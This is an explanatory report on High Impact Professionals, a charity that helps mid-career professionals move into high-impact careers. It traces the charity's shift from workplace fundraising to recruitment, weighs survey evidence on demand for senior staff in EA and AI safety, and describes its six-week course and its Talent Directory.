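# High Impact Professionals: the case for experienced professionals as an untapped resource, and the evidence for it

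## What is High Impact Professionals, and why does it say experienced people are underused?

High Impact Professionals (HIP) is a small charity that helps mid-career and senior workers do more good, mostly by helping them move into jobs it considers unusually valuable. Devon Fritz and Federico Speziali founded it through the 2021 incubation programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities and gives the new charities their first grants. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Presenting* (2021) lists more than 2,000 applications that year, 27 graduates and five new charities. HIP received $100,000, enough for its first full year. When HIP announced its launch, Fritz had worked for over 15 years in business, government and charities, including more than three years in senior posts at Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise money to charity. Speziali had set up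 payroll giving and two fundraising events at his start-up, which brought in over $40,000.

Nina Friedrich, now the executive director of High Impact Professionals (HIP), has a doctorate in mathematics from Cambridge and has since worked in software engineering and strategy consulting. In 2025 HIP ran all its programmes with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. By October 2026, when it advertised four posts, it had five people and planned to reach about 14 within two years. Its founders first set out to help people give money or time while staying in their jobs. Since 2023 HIP has concentrated on career changes, through a free six-week course and a database of candidates for recruiters. *High Impact Professionals*, a profile on the site of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, lists HIP's causes as global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and the reduction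 of global catastrophic risks, which are threats to a large part of humanity. HIP includes dangers from advanced AI among these risks.

HIP is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. They compare careers as well as charities, and HIP's argument relies on two terms from those comparisons.

Career capital means the skills, reputation, contacts and savings that let a person do more later. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that readers who find few entry-level jobs will probably need to build career capital first. Someone with 15 years in management has already built it, but it may not keep its value in a new field. A good reputation in banking, for example, may count for little with an animal charity.

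Counterfactual impact is the good an action does beyond what would have happened anyway. If a charity appoints a finance director and the runner-up would have done the job almost as well, the new director's counterfactual impact is only the difference between the two of them, however much good the finance department does. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced its interview with Fritz with a blunt test of this: "If you vanished from your job tomorrow, what would change?"

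### The argument and HIP's evidence for it

HIP's current argument, as summarised in its Giving What We Can profile, consists of four claims. Experienced people have skills, money and professional networks that could do far more for HIP's causes than they do now. Existing career guidance largely serves students and people early in their careers. Organisations that work on these causes struggle to find experienced staff and leaders. Their recruiting and outreach often fail to reach the people who could fill those posts. If all four claims hold, a modest amount of help should enable experienced people to contribute much more. The profile describes HIP but includes no outside assessment, because Giving What We Can does not evaluate individual charities itself.

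Experienced people have more skills, money and contacts than beginners, almost by definition. As evidence that they want to use them, High Impact Professionals cited surveys of the EA movement at its launch. More than half of the movement's members worked in the private sector, 55% wanted to donate more, and over a third wanted to volunteer as a way of becoming more involved. These figures show willingness among people inside the movement, but not how useful a logistics manager, for example, would be to a malaria charity.

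Others have argued independently of HIP that experienced people are useful. In 2022 Ben Snodin, who had left finance after five years for a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, wrote to people in his former position. He argued that mid-career people arrive with skills and can start work at once, which matters most where managers have little time to train anyone. He was writing about work on the long-term future, the part of EA he knew, and he acknowledged drawbacks, including less job security, a likely pay cut for people from finance or consulting, and many rejections. His evidence came from his own experience and the people he knew.

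HIP's view of career guidance is an observation about the field, and it gives no count of programmes or places to support it. Dom Jackman, who founded a careers site for people leaving corporate jobs and describes himself as an outsider to EA, reached the same view in 2026. He found the route into high-impact work strongest for people early in their careers, and saw nothing that connected operations directors and product leads with the roles where they could do most. One person who replied to Jackman, a 40-year-old mother of two with a mortgage, had spent a year and a half trying to make the move. An adviser had told her to lower her salary expectations and seek support from her family, and she answered that she *is* the family. That advice might suit a 23-year-old, but her case illustrates how guidance can fail to fit the circumstances of someone older.

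Others have also targeted experienced people, though. Training for Good, a charity from the same 2021 incubation round as HIP, planned a week-long retreat for executives with at least ten years' experience, to fill management gaps in EA organisations. Snodin and a colleague launched an advice website for mid-career people the following year. A co-director of EA Netherlands told Jackman that the group's target audience is mid-career professionals. HIP's claim still holds as a claim about where most of the effort goes.

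High Impact Professionals (HIP) suggests that recruiters overlook experienced people because their backgrounds are harder to interpret. In *Sign up for our Talent Directory* (2022), it particularly invited working professionals because "we think they are less legible to the community". A hiring manager at an EA organisation knows how to interpret a well-regarded fellowship or a student group presidency, but may not know what to make of a regional directorship at an insurer. HIP presented this as an opinion, but has since added some evidence from employers. In its 2024 funding appeal, it reported that the charity Family Empowerment Media had called the directory its top source of high-quality candidates and had hired two people through it. This shows that such candidates exist, but not how many suitable people other employers miss.

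### Do organisations lack senior people?

HIP's case depends most on its claim about demand for experienced people. If that claim were false, HIP would be preparing people for jobs that others could fill equally well. In support, the profile cites unnamed "surveys" suggesting that mid- and senior-level people are particularly valuable additions. The most likely source is Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. The forum is a meeting for leaders of organisations that build up the EA movement, and HIP prepared a memo for the 2025 meeting.

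Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 25 attendees to imagine a typical hiring round and name the sum that would make them indifferent between their first and second choice of candidate. It then asked what sum would make up for leaving the post empty.

| Average answer | Junior post | Senior post |
|---|---|---|
| First choice over second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice over an empty post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

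The same people rated skills from 1 to 7 by how valuable they would be to recruit for over the next five years. They gave leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 and philosophical training 3.0. Management and government experience also ranked high. People tend to acquire these highly rated skills by working for a long time, which fits HIP's argument well.

The dollar figures warrant more caution. Respondents had half an hour for the whole survey, and some found these questions too hard. Their answers typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude, so a few very large ones pull the averages up. Rethink Priorities warns that the results may partly reflect confusion. The questions were also about a typical senior hire for the respondent's own organisation, who might have spent an entire career inside the movement, so a newcomer from consulting could be worth much more or much less.

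Earlier surveys produced even larger sums, but their questions were about losing an existing employee for three years. A forum post, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on …*, compares the 2017 and 2018 results with what the organisations did. Leaders valued a recent senior hire in the millions, yet they hired gradually and sometimes turned away applicants who looked qualified. One explanation the post considers is that the survey answers were wrong.

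### The objection that jobs are scarce

In 2024 HIP asked for $30,000 on Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects, to run one round of its course. Tony Gao, who had given $20, commented on the proposal, *Impact Accelerator Program*, that more people seemed to want high-impact jobs than there were jobs. He reasoned that nobody would donate to a charity that already had more money than it could use, and asked why donors should subsidise training more candidates when there were already too many.

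Another donor, Jason, replied that the surplus seemed to him to be of people in their twenties, while experienced professionals were in relatively short supply. Friedrich, answering for HIP, said that organisations hiring mid-career and senior staff still have trouble finding exceptional people, and that the top candidate is often much stronger than the next. He added that HIP's participants do not all compete for existing posts, because it also encourages them to found organisations, join boards or advise others, and to consider starting companies in order to donate the proceeds.

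Gao's premise about numbers is sound, and HIP's founders relied on it at the launch, citing an estimate of 47 to 124 rejected applicants per EA job as a reason to help people do good *outside* such jobs. Competition has not eased since. In the EA Forum post *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful*, abrahamrowe (2025), a recruiter who had helped with several dozen hiring rounds at around 15 organisations, reported hundreds or thousands of candidates for each role. According to *Applying to EA orgs?* (Farestvedt and Williamson, 2025), Amalie Farestvedt had applied to 16 EA organisations and spent more than 100 hours on the search by the time she became a recruiter at Ambitious Impact, the new name of HIP's incubator. She had already held four part-time EA roles and sat on a charity's board for two years.

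Yet abrahamrowe also found that the organisations struggled to get the people they wanted, despite all those applications. An organisation can have many applicants and still face a shortage if most of them lack the skill it needs. This is Jason's main point in his reply, and it answers the objection as Gao stated it.

Friedrich's point about the top candidate is weaker than it looks, because the runner-up is no further behind, proportionally, in senior hiring than in junior hiring. On the Rethink Priorities averages, an organisation that falls back on its second choice loses about 31% of the value of a senior hire and about 33% of the value of a junior one. The sums at stake are around five times larger for a senior post, so HIP can add a great deal of value by finding an excellent extra candidate for one. But when that person beats a decent runner-up, the gain is nearer to $455,000 than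 to the full $1.45 million, even if one takes the averages at face value.

A jobseeker replying to Jackman made a stronger version of Gao's objection, saying that everyone agrees organisations need experienced people, but few have permanent positions to offer them. Job advertisements seem to support this. 80,000 Hours found fewer AI jobs on its board for senior people than for mid-level people. It also said that it often hears from employers who would love to hire people with many years or decades of experience, and that organisations may not advertise such roles publicly. But wanting to hire someone is poor evidence of having the budget to do so, and the leaders at the 2024 forum were short of money too. They told Rethink Priorities that their organisations could productively use another $86 million over the following year.

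The same limit applies to founders. A participant who starts a charity creates new jobs, which Gao leaves out by treating the number of jobs as fixed, but someone has to fund them. Founders who bring in new donors or earn revenue increase the total funding, while those who apply to the usual EA funders compete for grants instead of jobs.

### What AI safety employers look for

The most recent evidence on demand comes from AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing great harm. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), two of the organisation's staff asked 38 leaders in the field about hiring. The leaders struggled to find people who could be great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The first two groups fit HIP's audience. But the respondents considered one to three years of policy experience plenty, and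 the article tells readers they do not need ten or more. Similarly, in *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* by BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, hiring managers at more than ten organisations wanted people who can own and lead a piece of work, and can prove it through either years of employment or a few impressive projects.

MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, provides stronger evidence that senior people are needed. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main bottleneck in technical work was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Each supervisor can take on only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need little guidance. AI tools have added to the demand for experience. Interviewees reported that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly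 designed, whereas juniors often accept it and someone must later rewrite it. In governance, organisations mainly lacked people with direct experience of how government works. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and it conducted fewer interviews on governance than on technical work.

The supervisors in shortest supply are people with seniority in AI safety research itself, which a career in another field does not provide. HIP's typical participant comes closer to filling the other shortages, in operations and politics. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes senior operators and people with deep knowledge of the field as scarce. It also finds some signs of a need for experienced political operators, but says that information on governance needs is limited. It notes that organisations often fill grantmaking posts with quite junior people, although only a few dozen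 people worldwide do this work in AI safety.

Experienced applicants still find the field hard to enter. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 13 people, averaging 15 years in technology, law, policy, consulting and similar work, who described entering the field as the most complicated career move they had ever made. One explanation is that they lack what a commenter on Jackman's post calls context, meaning knowledge of the field's ideas and people. The commenter thinks organisations are desperate for experienced people who have context, especially as leaders, but not for experienced people in general. Another explanation comes from a critic commenting on *AI safety is maturing*, who attributed the field's strong preference for insiders to the tribalism of a young community.

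Both explanations fit what employers told MATS Research about how they choose. Employers most trust having worked with the candidate, or a strong recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, and they rate these above credentials, interviews and even publications. This is reasonable for each employer, because a bad hire does serious damage when there are so few supervisors, but it excludes nearly everyone who has made a career elsewhere. Newcomers can learn the ideas fairly quickly. Several leaders told 80,000 Hours that, outside technical research, a BlueDot course or a fellowship can give a capable applicant enough background to be hired. Finding a referee whom the employer already trusts takes longer, and 15 years of good references from another industry do little to make up for not having one.

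## How did HIP's plan change from workplace giving to career changes?

HIP began by helping people do good from the jobs they already had, rather than move into jobs like these. It took the idea from its incubator, Charity Entrepreneurship. *Top EA Meta Charity Ideas for the 2021 Incubation Program* described three kinds of organisation the incubator wanted applicants to found, including one it called "earning to give +". Earning to give means taking well-paid work to donate a large share of the income. The plus sign covered other things such a person could do from an ordinary workplace, such as running fundraisers, persuading an employer to match staff donations, and interesting colleagues in EA. They could also teach EA organisations how businesses manage people, communicate and make decisions.

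Charity Entrepreneurship hoped this would ease the movement's shortage of impactful jobs and its insularity, which often led members to reinvent practices that already existed elsewhere. The incubator also wanted founders who were keen to help people later in their careers, so the interest in experienced workers predates HIP.

### The 2021 plan

When it launched in October 2021, HIP defined its audience as working members of the movement whose main path to impact was outside their day job. When a reader asked for examples, HIP suggested a lawyer offering free services, a banker earning to give, an entrepreneur mentoring growing charities, and someone at a technology company introducing donation matching.

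An organisation's theory of change is its account of how its activities lead, step by step, to the results it wants. HIP's started with a community of professionals and a matchmaking service that would connect them with organisations needing help. On that base HIP planned three kinds of work, which it called pillars:

- **Donations.** HIP would help people give more, for example by negotiating a higher salary or using an employer's matching scheme, and choose more effective charities.
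- **Collaboration.** It would work out which tasks charities could outsource, and find professionals with the skills to do them.
- **Workplace altruism.** It would coach people in setting up fundraising events, donation matching or volunteering time at their companies.

Besides the surveys showing that members wanted to donate and volunteer more, HIP cited one in which over a third of respondents chose earning to give as their career path, more than chose any other. In another survey, of 29 organisations that support the movement, most strongly wanted more varied sources of funding. HIP also cited the 2019 EA Survey, in which 29% of respondents said a lack of suitable job openings kept them from becoming more involved, and 23% said EA jobs were too hard to get. HIP gave these figures, along with the high rejection rate for EA jobs, as its reason for helping people in the jobs they already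 had. A path outside EA organisations could include far more people, and might keep them from drifting away from the movement.

The surveys showed that many people could not get EA jobs and were willing to do something else. They could not show that HIP's help would lead anyone to do more, so HIP planned cheap pilots to find out. It listed four assumptions, which were that professionals want more impact, that fundraising events would give it to them, that HIP could make the events succeed, and that enough people would run them without much support. HIP thought the incubator's research had settled the first assumption. Its first pilot mainly tested the second and third.

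### The fundraising pilot

During the 2021 giving season, when people donate most, at the end of the year, HIP supported eight campaigns at eight companies. Speziali later said that HIP had worked mainly with EA members at companies already in its network, or with people who approached it. In *Fundraising Campaigns at Your Organization*, High Impact Professionals (2022) reported about $240,000 in donations that would not have happened otherwise. The mean was about $30,000 per campaign, but the median was only $3,900. On average, the organisers spent 20 hours on each campaign and HIP spent five.

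HIP calculated that the campaigns raised an average of $786 per hour. For comparison, it assumed that a year of direct work (a job at a high-impact organisation) does as much good as donating between $100,000 and $1 million. Spread over 1,800 to 2,200 working hours, this averaged $290 per hour, so campaigns looked about 2.7 times as effective. HIP recommended campaigns as a seasonal side project rather than a year-round replacement for direct work, because the results might not scale.

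Most of the money came from a campaign at one company. HIP put the average without that campaign at $4,000, so the other seven campaigns raised about $28,000 in total and the largest raised roughly $212,000. HIP also recalculated its hourly figure without the largest campaign and got $343, still above $290. But $4,000 for 25 hours of work is only $160 an hour.

The likely explanation is that HIP calculated an hourly rate for each campaign and then averaged the rates, which gives a quick campaign as much weight as a slow one. If one campaign raised $5,000 in five hours and another raised $3,000 in 35, their rates would be $1,000 and about $86 an hour, which average $543. But together they would have raised $8,000 in 40 hours, or $200 an hour.

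| | Average hourly rate, as HIP gave it | Total money divided by total hours |
|---|---|---|
| All eight campaigns | $786 | about $1,200 |
| Without the largest | $343 | about $160 |

Dividing total money by total hours gives a fairer comparison with a job because it counts every hour equally. The figure of $160 an hour for the other campaigns may be slightly too low. If HIP did average the rates, its two figures imply that the largest campaign took around 55 hours. That leaves about 21 hours for each of the others and raises their rate to roughly $190, which is still well below the benchmark. So on HIP's assumptions, the campaigns beat direct work only because of one company.

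The benchmark is very uncertain, and HIP deliberately set it high to avoid overstating its campaigns' results. It noted that 80,000 Hours had mentioned a value of $100,000 for a year of direct work, which could be wrong by a factor of ten. Over 2,000 hours, $100,000 is $50 an hour, which even the seven smaller campaigns exceeded.

Readers questioned the statistics. HIP had given a "90% confidence interval" of $80 to $140,000 for the money a campaign raised. David Reinstein pointed out that HIP's figures were ranges of the observed data, whereas a confidence interval expresses uncertainty about an average, and asked HIP to correct the text. He did not object to the width of the ranges, since the confidence intervals he calculated from HIP's graphs were also wide.

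Separately, Sean Lawrence said he could learn little from the hourly range, $7 to $3,100, except that the data were few or highly variable. Speziali agreed that more data would help and attributed the spread to a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large results make up most of the total. Donations often follow this pattern, which is a good reason not to dismiss the largest campaign as a fluke. But eight campaigns are too few to show whether such a success happens once in eight attempts or once in 80. If it happens once in 80 and the other campaigns average $4,000, the average campaign would raise about $6,600 instead of $30,000.

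Vasco Grilo asked how much of the money people would have donated anyway, and cited a model whose best estimate was that 19.6% of such donations would not have been made otherwise. High Impact Professionals had called its estimate conservative but had not stated the percentage it used, so the $240,000 figure is hard to check.

In its September 2022 fundraising playbook, High Impact Professionals said it wanted to help 30 campaigns that year. Thirty campaigns would have raised $900,000 at the 2021 average, or $120,000 at the average excluding that year's largest campaign. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's profile of HIP, the total raised by August 2023 was just over $280,000. If that includes the $240,000 from 2021, as seems likely, later campaigns added only about $40,000. The profile doesn't give the number of campaigns, so it is unclear whether few people ran one, most raised little,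 or both.

Workplace fundraising was more reliable for One for the World, a charity that asks people to give 1% of their income. Lewars and Speziali (2022) reported in *Book a corporate event for Giving Season* that the charity had raised $600,000 in one-off donations from about 60 company talks, or $10,000 per talk. Its staff gave the talks, whereas HIP relied on companies' employees to organise campaigns themselves. In autumn 2022, HIP joined One for the World and Giving What We Can in offering events to companies.

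### From fundraising to recruitment

By then HIP had also begun to recruit. As late as June 2022, High Impact Professionals' *New Resource* had described HIP's focus as workplace initiatives and EA groups within companies and professions. That month HIP also published an overview of what people in the private sector could do, and argued that the movement needed to respect for-profit careers because they could absorb so many people. But the overview also presented volunteering as a stepping stone to an EA job, because it let experienced people try the work before committing, build credentials, and gain confidence that they were good enough to apply. HIP had seen this happen several times, including among its own volunteers. A commenter asked which path was the most promising and whether HIP would eventually concentrate on a few of them.

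On 30 September 2022, the day after it released the fundraising playbook, High Impact Professionals offered to find candidates for fully remote posts at EA organisations. It would start with a few organisations and expand or shrink the service depending on the results. In November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, leaving grantees of its charitable arm, the Future Fund, unsure about their funding. In *A job matching service for affected FTXFF grantees*, High Impact Professionals (2022) invited them to join a list of candidates it would share with employers. A month later it opened a similar list to anyone in the movement who wanted a high-impact job.

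This list grew into the Talent Directory. When HIP presented it to recruiters in April 2023, it had about 600 candidates and more than 20 organisations were already using it (High Impact Professionals, 2023, *Talent Directory for EA Hiring Managers/Recruiters and Job Seekers*). A week earlier, HIP had announced the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP), its six-week group course.

HIP had little evidence at this point that recruitment worked better than fundraising. Five months after the offer to Future Fund grantees, a reader asked how many people had found work through it. HIP said it did not know, because a survey would be costly and it had prioritised new features. By August 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship's profile credited the directory with at least two moves into high-impact roles. Nineteen people had taken the course, and HIP expected one or two senior people to change jobs as a result.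 The profile estimated the directory's benefits at 2.7 times its costs and the course's at 1.6 times, but both estimates rested on very few career changes.

HIP explained the change in November 2024, when a reader of its funding appeal asked about earlier results. It wrote that, after trying various strategies, it had found that "on the margin, talent holds the most transformative potential today". In other words, it believed that a little more effort spent getting people into better roles would do more good than the same effort spent raising money. It supported this with five career transitions from the course's 2023 pilot, but gave no comparison with fundraising.

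The fundraising totals fit this explanation. One large success followed by little growth would give a small charity reason to try something else, though this is an inference from the figures, not a reason HIP gave. The collapse of FTX probably did not cause the change. HIP had offered to recruit for organisations weeks earlier, and new donations become more valuable when a movement loses a major donor.

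High Impact Professionals (HIP) later took down its public lists of EA groups in workplaces and professions, which it had stopped updating some time before. It said its focus had shifted to structured programmes for mid-career people. Giving remained part of its work, but in a new form. Since July 2024, HIP has encouraged people to pledge part of their income to charity.

### Who paid for it

A single private donor gave half of HIP's seed funding, which HIP cited as an example of what small donors can do for new projects. In May 2022 the Future Fund granted HIP $320,000, according to *High Impact Professionals (organization)*, a reference page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. By August 2023 HIP had raised $680,000 in total and had a team of three.

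High Impact Professionals was still short of money after it started the new programmes. In November 2024 it had enough to last until February, and asked for at least $136,000 to fund its two posts for another year. A grant from Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, then extended its funding by two years.

### Has the focus narrowed?

HIP now offers fewer kinds of help, and its course is only for mid-career and senior people, while the original plan covered working members of the movement at any level. But HIP has not narrowed its causes, and still helps people move into global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, recently shifted its focus mainly to AI safety, as the funder Coefficient Giving notes in *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026).

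Ameer Virani, for example, had worked in responsible tourism for a decade when he took HIP's course in 2024. He then went through Charity Entrepreneurship's incubator and co-founded Scale Welfare, which looks for ways to improve the lives of farmed fish in the Philippines and Vietnam. Simon Ling, a children's gastroenterologist, had considered only large, well-known charities before the course. In June 2025 he became executive director of High Impact Medicine, which helps doctors redirect their careers.

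According to HIP's 2024 appeal, a third participant returned to AI safety after a three-year break. They worked as a contractor for Utah's Office of AI Policy and later co-founded Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing that matters morally. HIP and its funder chose these cases to illustrate the programme, so the cases show the range of causes participants enter but not how many enter each.

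In 2026 HIP began to broaden its programmes again. In May it added a track for aspiring founders, after noticing that many participants had started organisations even though the programmes had no content designed for founders. In the autumn it set a target of hundreds of career transitions a year, alongside its planned growth to about 14 people. It is recruiting a director of operations, whose first task will be to set HIP up as an independent nonprofit, and a manager to select participants for the course. Selection currently limits how many people HIP can help.

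The target looks less ambitious relative to the number of staff. In 2025 HIP counted more than 50 transitions with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, or about 31 per full-time position. At that rate 14 people would support over 400 a year, so supporting 200 would require less than half that rate. However, volunteers lead almost all the course's groups, so HIP would also need many more volunteers. It also hopes to save staff time with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Discussing this work recently, Friedrich estimated that HIP now makes three to four times as many referrals in about the same time, and mentioned automated matching for the directory.

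HIP is also hiring someone to create new routes into high-impact work, possibly starting with a self-guided programme open to anyone, not just experienced professionals. It piloted a self-guided version of its course in 2025, and that September it reported 11 giving pledges from the pilot and no confirmed career transitions. These results give little indication yet of how well the new programme would work.

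## How is an experienced professional supposed to end up doing more good?

The taught course, the Impact Accelerator Program (IAP), is still HIP's main way of moving people into high-impact roles. HIP designed it to address the reasons experienced people who already know EA's ideas don't act on them. Many feel alone in wanting to change, have little time and no structure, and don't know their options. Others have nobody to hold them to a plan, or can't work out a concrete next step.

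Ruth, an invented applicant, has run logistics for a supermarket chain for 15 years and wants to put her skills to better use.

### Getting a place

Ruth fits the description in High Impact Professionals' *Applications open for the Impact Accelerator Program*, which announces the round running from 26 October to 6 December 2026. HIP wants mid-career or senior people who are sympathetic to EA, don't yet work at a high-impact organisation, and have thought about how to do the most good. These are guidelines, and HIP encourages people who don't meet them all to apply too.

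HIP then selects participants strictly. Its director explains in *Learnings from running programs for busy people (MCF 2025 memo)* (Friedrich, 2025) that weak participants may well stay to the end, and that the greater risk of admitting them is losing the strongest ones. This makes sense because participants spend much of the course advising each other. The most common feedback after the first week is about the high calibre of the group. Friedrich calls this explanation for strict selection a theory. The feedback is consistent with it, but only a comparison with less selective groups would test it.

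Selection is also the bottleneck that High Impact Professionals (HIP) set out to relieve by hiring in October 2026. The course had grown quickly by then, from 55 people in the fifth round, the largest up to that point, to about 210 across the eighth and ninth combined. Volunteers can lead more groups, but someone still has to judge every application. A shortage of strong applicants could also be part of the problem, since HIP's proposal on Manifund listed that among the most likely causes of failure. A new recruitment manager would help more directly with judging applications than with that shortage.

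Devon Fritz's book is meant to serve as a substitute for people who can't take part in the course and to attract applicants to it (Fritz, 2026, *Announcing The High-Impact Professional's Playbook*).

### Six weeks and after

If HIP accepts Ruth, she spends two to three hours a week on readings and a workbook, and an hour and a half in an online group session. That comes to 21 to 27 hours over the six weeks, which is feasible alongside a full-time job. HIP gives busy people structure by showing them the whole programme at the start and building each week on the one before, so that they lose something if they miss a session.

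The first session deals with isolation. After a short introduction, participants talk in pairs. They also get a set of slides with everyone's biography and goals, and a weekly reminder to arrange a call with somebody new.

From the second week, the groups hold what HIP calls mastermind sessions, in which one person describes their biggest obstacle to changing career and the others suggest ways around it. Fritz, who led the first round in 2023 with his co-founder, was surprised by how often the obstacle was imposter syndrome, the feeling that one is less able than one's colleagues and succeeded by luck. He doubts that 45 minutes of discussion cures anyone of it, but some of the others begin to question their own doubts when they see someone with an impressive CV feel the same way. He also suggests imagining a friend with the same record and asking whether that friend would seem like a fraud.

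This helps people who underrate their ability, but it does less for those who expect rejection because they understand the job market. Experienced applicants do face many rejections.

The first round included two weeks on EA's ideas, two on the paths open to professionals and two on participants' own barriers, partly using what they had written in their applications. The current version leads more directly to a written plan. By the end, Ruth should know how she could have the most impact with her career and what to do next, and she should already have begun. She could start without resigning, for example by adding a mission statement to her LinkedIn profile or writing to someone who runs operations at a malaria charity. These steps take little effort, but they show other people what she intends to do, and she may learn something about the work.

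The group meets twice more, about one and two months after the course, and former participants then have monthly meetings. This follow-up matters because most career changes happen only in the months after the course, when participants no longer have weekly deadlines.

### How to compare the options

Ruth has to choose between quite different futures before she can write her plan. In the Clearer Thinking interview *How to use your career to help the world (with Devon Fritz)* (Greenberg, 2026), Fritz said he makes this kind of choice by closing his eyes, imagining that he had never existed, and asking how the world would differ. Spencer Greenberg, the host, gave the example of a doctor who saves lives but has a negative counterfactual impact, because the likely replacement would have done the job better.

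Fritz repeats the exercise every six months to a year. At the end of 2025 he left his job as chief operating officer of Ambitious Impact after about two years, because he had trained the staff to do what only he could do when he arrived.

Fritz thinks charities offer many neglected opportunities. A charity can survive for decades by persuading funders, whether or not it helps anyone, whereas a company whose product nobody buys soon closes. He concludes that a capable newcomer can make large improvements. But the same reasoning should make Ruth cautious, because a sector in which ineffective organisations survive must include many employers for whom good logistics would achieve little.

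To bring in everything else she cares about, Fritz recommends a weighted factor model. Ruth lists her options, decides which factors matter and how much weight each deserves, and scores every option on every factor. She then multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. These invented scores run from 1 to 10:

| Option | Impact (40%) | Personal fit (30%) | Income (20%) | Security (10%) | Total |
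|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, donate and join a charity's board | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 6.3 |
| Run operations at a malaria charity | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6.7 |
| Found a charity | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.7 |

The malaria charity scores slightly higher than the other options. Suppose Ruth then learns that the charity has another finalist nearly as good as she is. By the counterfactual test, her impact there is smaller than she thought, so she lowers that score from 7 to 5. The charity's total drops to 5.9, and staying where she is becomes the best option.

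Fritz has found that the option that scores highest rarely surprises people. He suggests imagining life with that option to check whether the model left something out. Greenberg also goes back and forth between the numbers and his intuition. If most people already know what they want to do, the exercise mainly gives them the confidence to do it, and the group's encouragement may matter more than the spreadsheet.

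Fritz also believes that small changes of direction can increase a person's impact by orders of magnitude, according to Business Fights Poverty's *Devon Fritz, Author of The High-Impact Professional's Playbook*, a summary of another interview. The method can't show differences that large, because on a scale from 1 to 10 no option can score more than ten times as high as another. If the charity job did 100 times as much good as staying, Ruth's scores of 4 and 7 would hide almost all of the difference. Someone who shares Fritz's belief would do better to estimate impact separately and use the weighted model to choose among options with similar estimates.

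The publisher's description of *The High-Impact Professional's Playbook* (Fritz, 2026) outlines a similar process, in which readers use their values and strengths to develop an "ABZ" plan: a preferred path, an alternative, and a fallback if both fail, which for Ruth could be the supermarket.

### Doing good without leaving

Professionals can stay in their jobs without giving up on doing more good, as Vox's *The simple question that could change your career* (2026) says in its subtitle. Speziali, for example, raised about 25,000 Swiss francs in the first year at his start-up of about 15 people, after simply proposing a fundraiser to the chief technology officer. Fritz estimates that this could save about eight lives, at a commonly quoted cost of $3,000 each, though he warns against taking such numbers literally.

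Fritz advises finding an ally first and then presenting the idea in terms of what the employer wants, such as keeping its staff. Large companies that already have a giving scheme are hard to influence. At these companies, he has mostly seen people succeed by telling colleagues about donation matching that the company offers but does not advertise.

Ruth could also lend her skills. One agile coach, who trains teams in a project management method, brought together about 30 others to coach high-impact organisations for free. Serving on a charity's board may take only a few hours a quarter, and Fritz thinks EA charities particularly need board members with ordinary professional skills from outside the movement. He also values mentoring, because mentors tend to pass on what they know best in the first few hours.

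Still, he ranks a career change above donations for most people. He told Greenberg that their talent is worth more to the field than their money unless they can give millions a year, but he gave no figures to support this judgement.

### Getting in front of employers

If Ruth decides to move, she can join the Talent Directory. Recruiters request access and filter the profiles by type and level of experience, preferred causes, location and familiarity with EA. HIP marks the profiles of people who have completed the course, to show that they have taken active steps. Employers can also send HIP a job description and receive suggested candidates.

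In September 2025 the directory had more than 4,000 profiles, and High Impact Professionals knew of 22 hires, or about one for every 180 profiles. Employers and candidates often report hires late or not at all, so the real number is probably higher. Even so, Ruth can't count on the directory alone to find her a job.

Employers trust the word of someone who has assessed the candidate, and a feature called Top Candidates comes closer to giving them that. When an organisation turns down a strong finalist, it can include a private link in the rejection email. The finalist decides whether to sign up, so the organisation doesn't have to share their data. Other recruiters can then see who has impressed an employer like them. More than 200 people from about 40 organisations had joined when Friedrich (2025), in *More Sharing of Top Candidates*, urged more employers to take part. HIP did not yet know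 of any hires through Top Candidates, though most of the candidates had joined only that year. The feature also can't help Ruth until she has reached a final round somewhere.

Sharing applicants between AI safety organisations is still slow. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI safety please* (2026), the director of Frame, a programme for people who communicate about the field, complained about the steps needed to get names from another organisation's pool, even when the applicants had agreed to this. Those applicants would then have to answer similar questions again on Frame's form. One commenter suggested HIP's directory, and another said that Kairos was piloting its own shared pool.

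### Volunteering, pledging and founding

Ruth could also find a job through volunteering. HIP keeps a list that matches course participants with organisations that need skilled help, and Fritz has seen many people get jobs this way without competing against the usual 200 or so applicants. The offer has to be specific. A designer might write to a charity about a fault on its website and explain how to fix it, while Ruth might offer to review how a charity delivers its bed nets. She would find out whether she likes the work, and the charity would see how she does it. Employers in AI safety told MATS Research that they trust seeing someone's work more than interviews or credentials. But this route favours people with spare evenings, which a parent with a mortgage and a demanding job may not have.

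A giving pledge takes much less time. Giving What We Can's 10% Pledge is a lifetime promise to give at least a tenth of one's income, and its Trial Pledge is a time-limited version. Friedrich likes to include pledges in a career course because participants can take them immediately, while a new job depends on an employer. HIP reported 78 pledges after seven rounds of the course and 80 after nine, although the eighth and ninth rounds added 210 participants. Either very few of the new participants pledged, or HIP's count is out of date.

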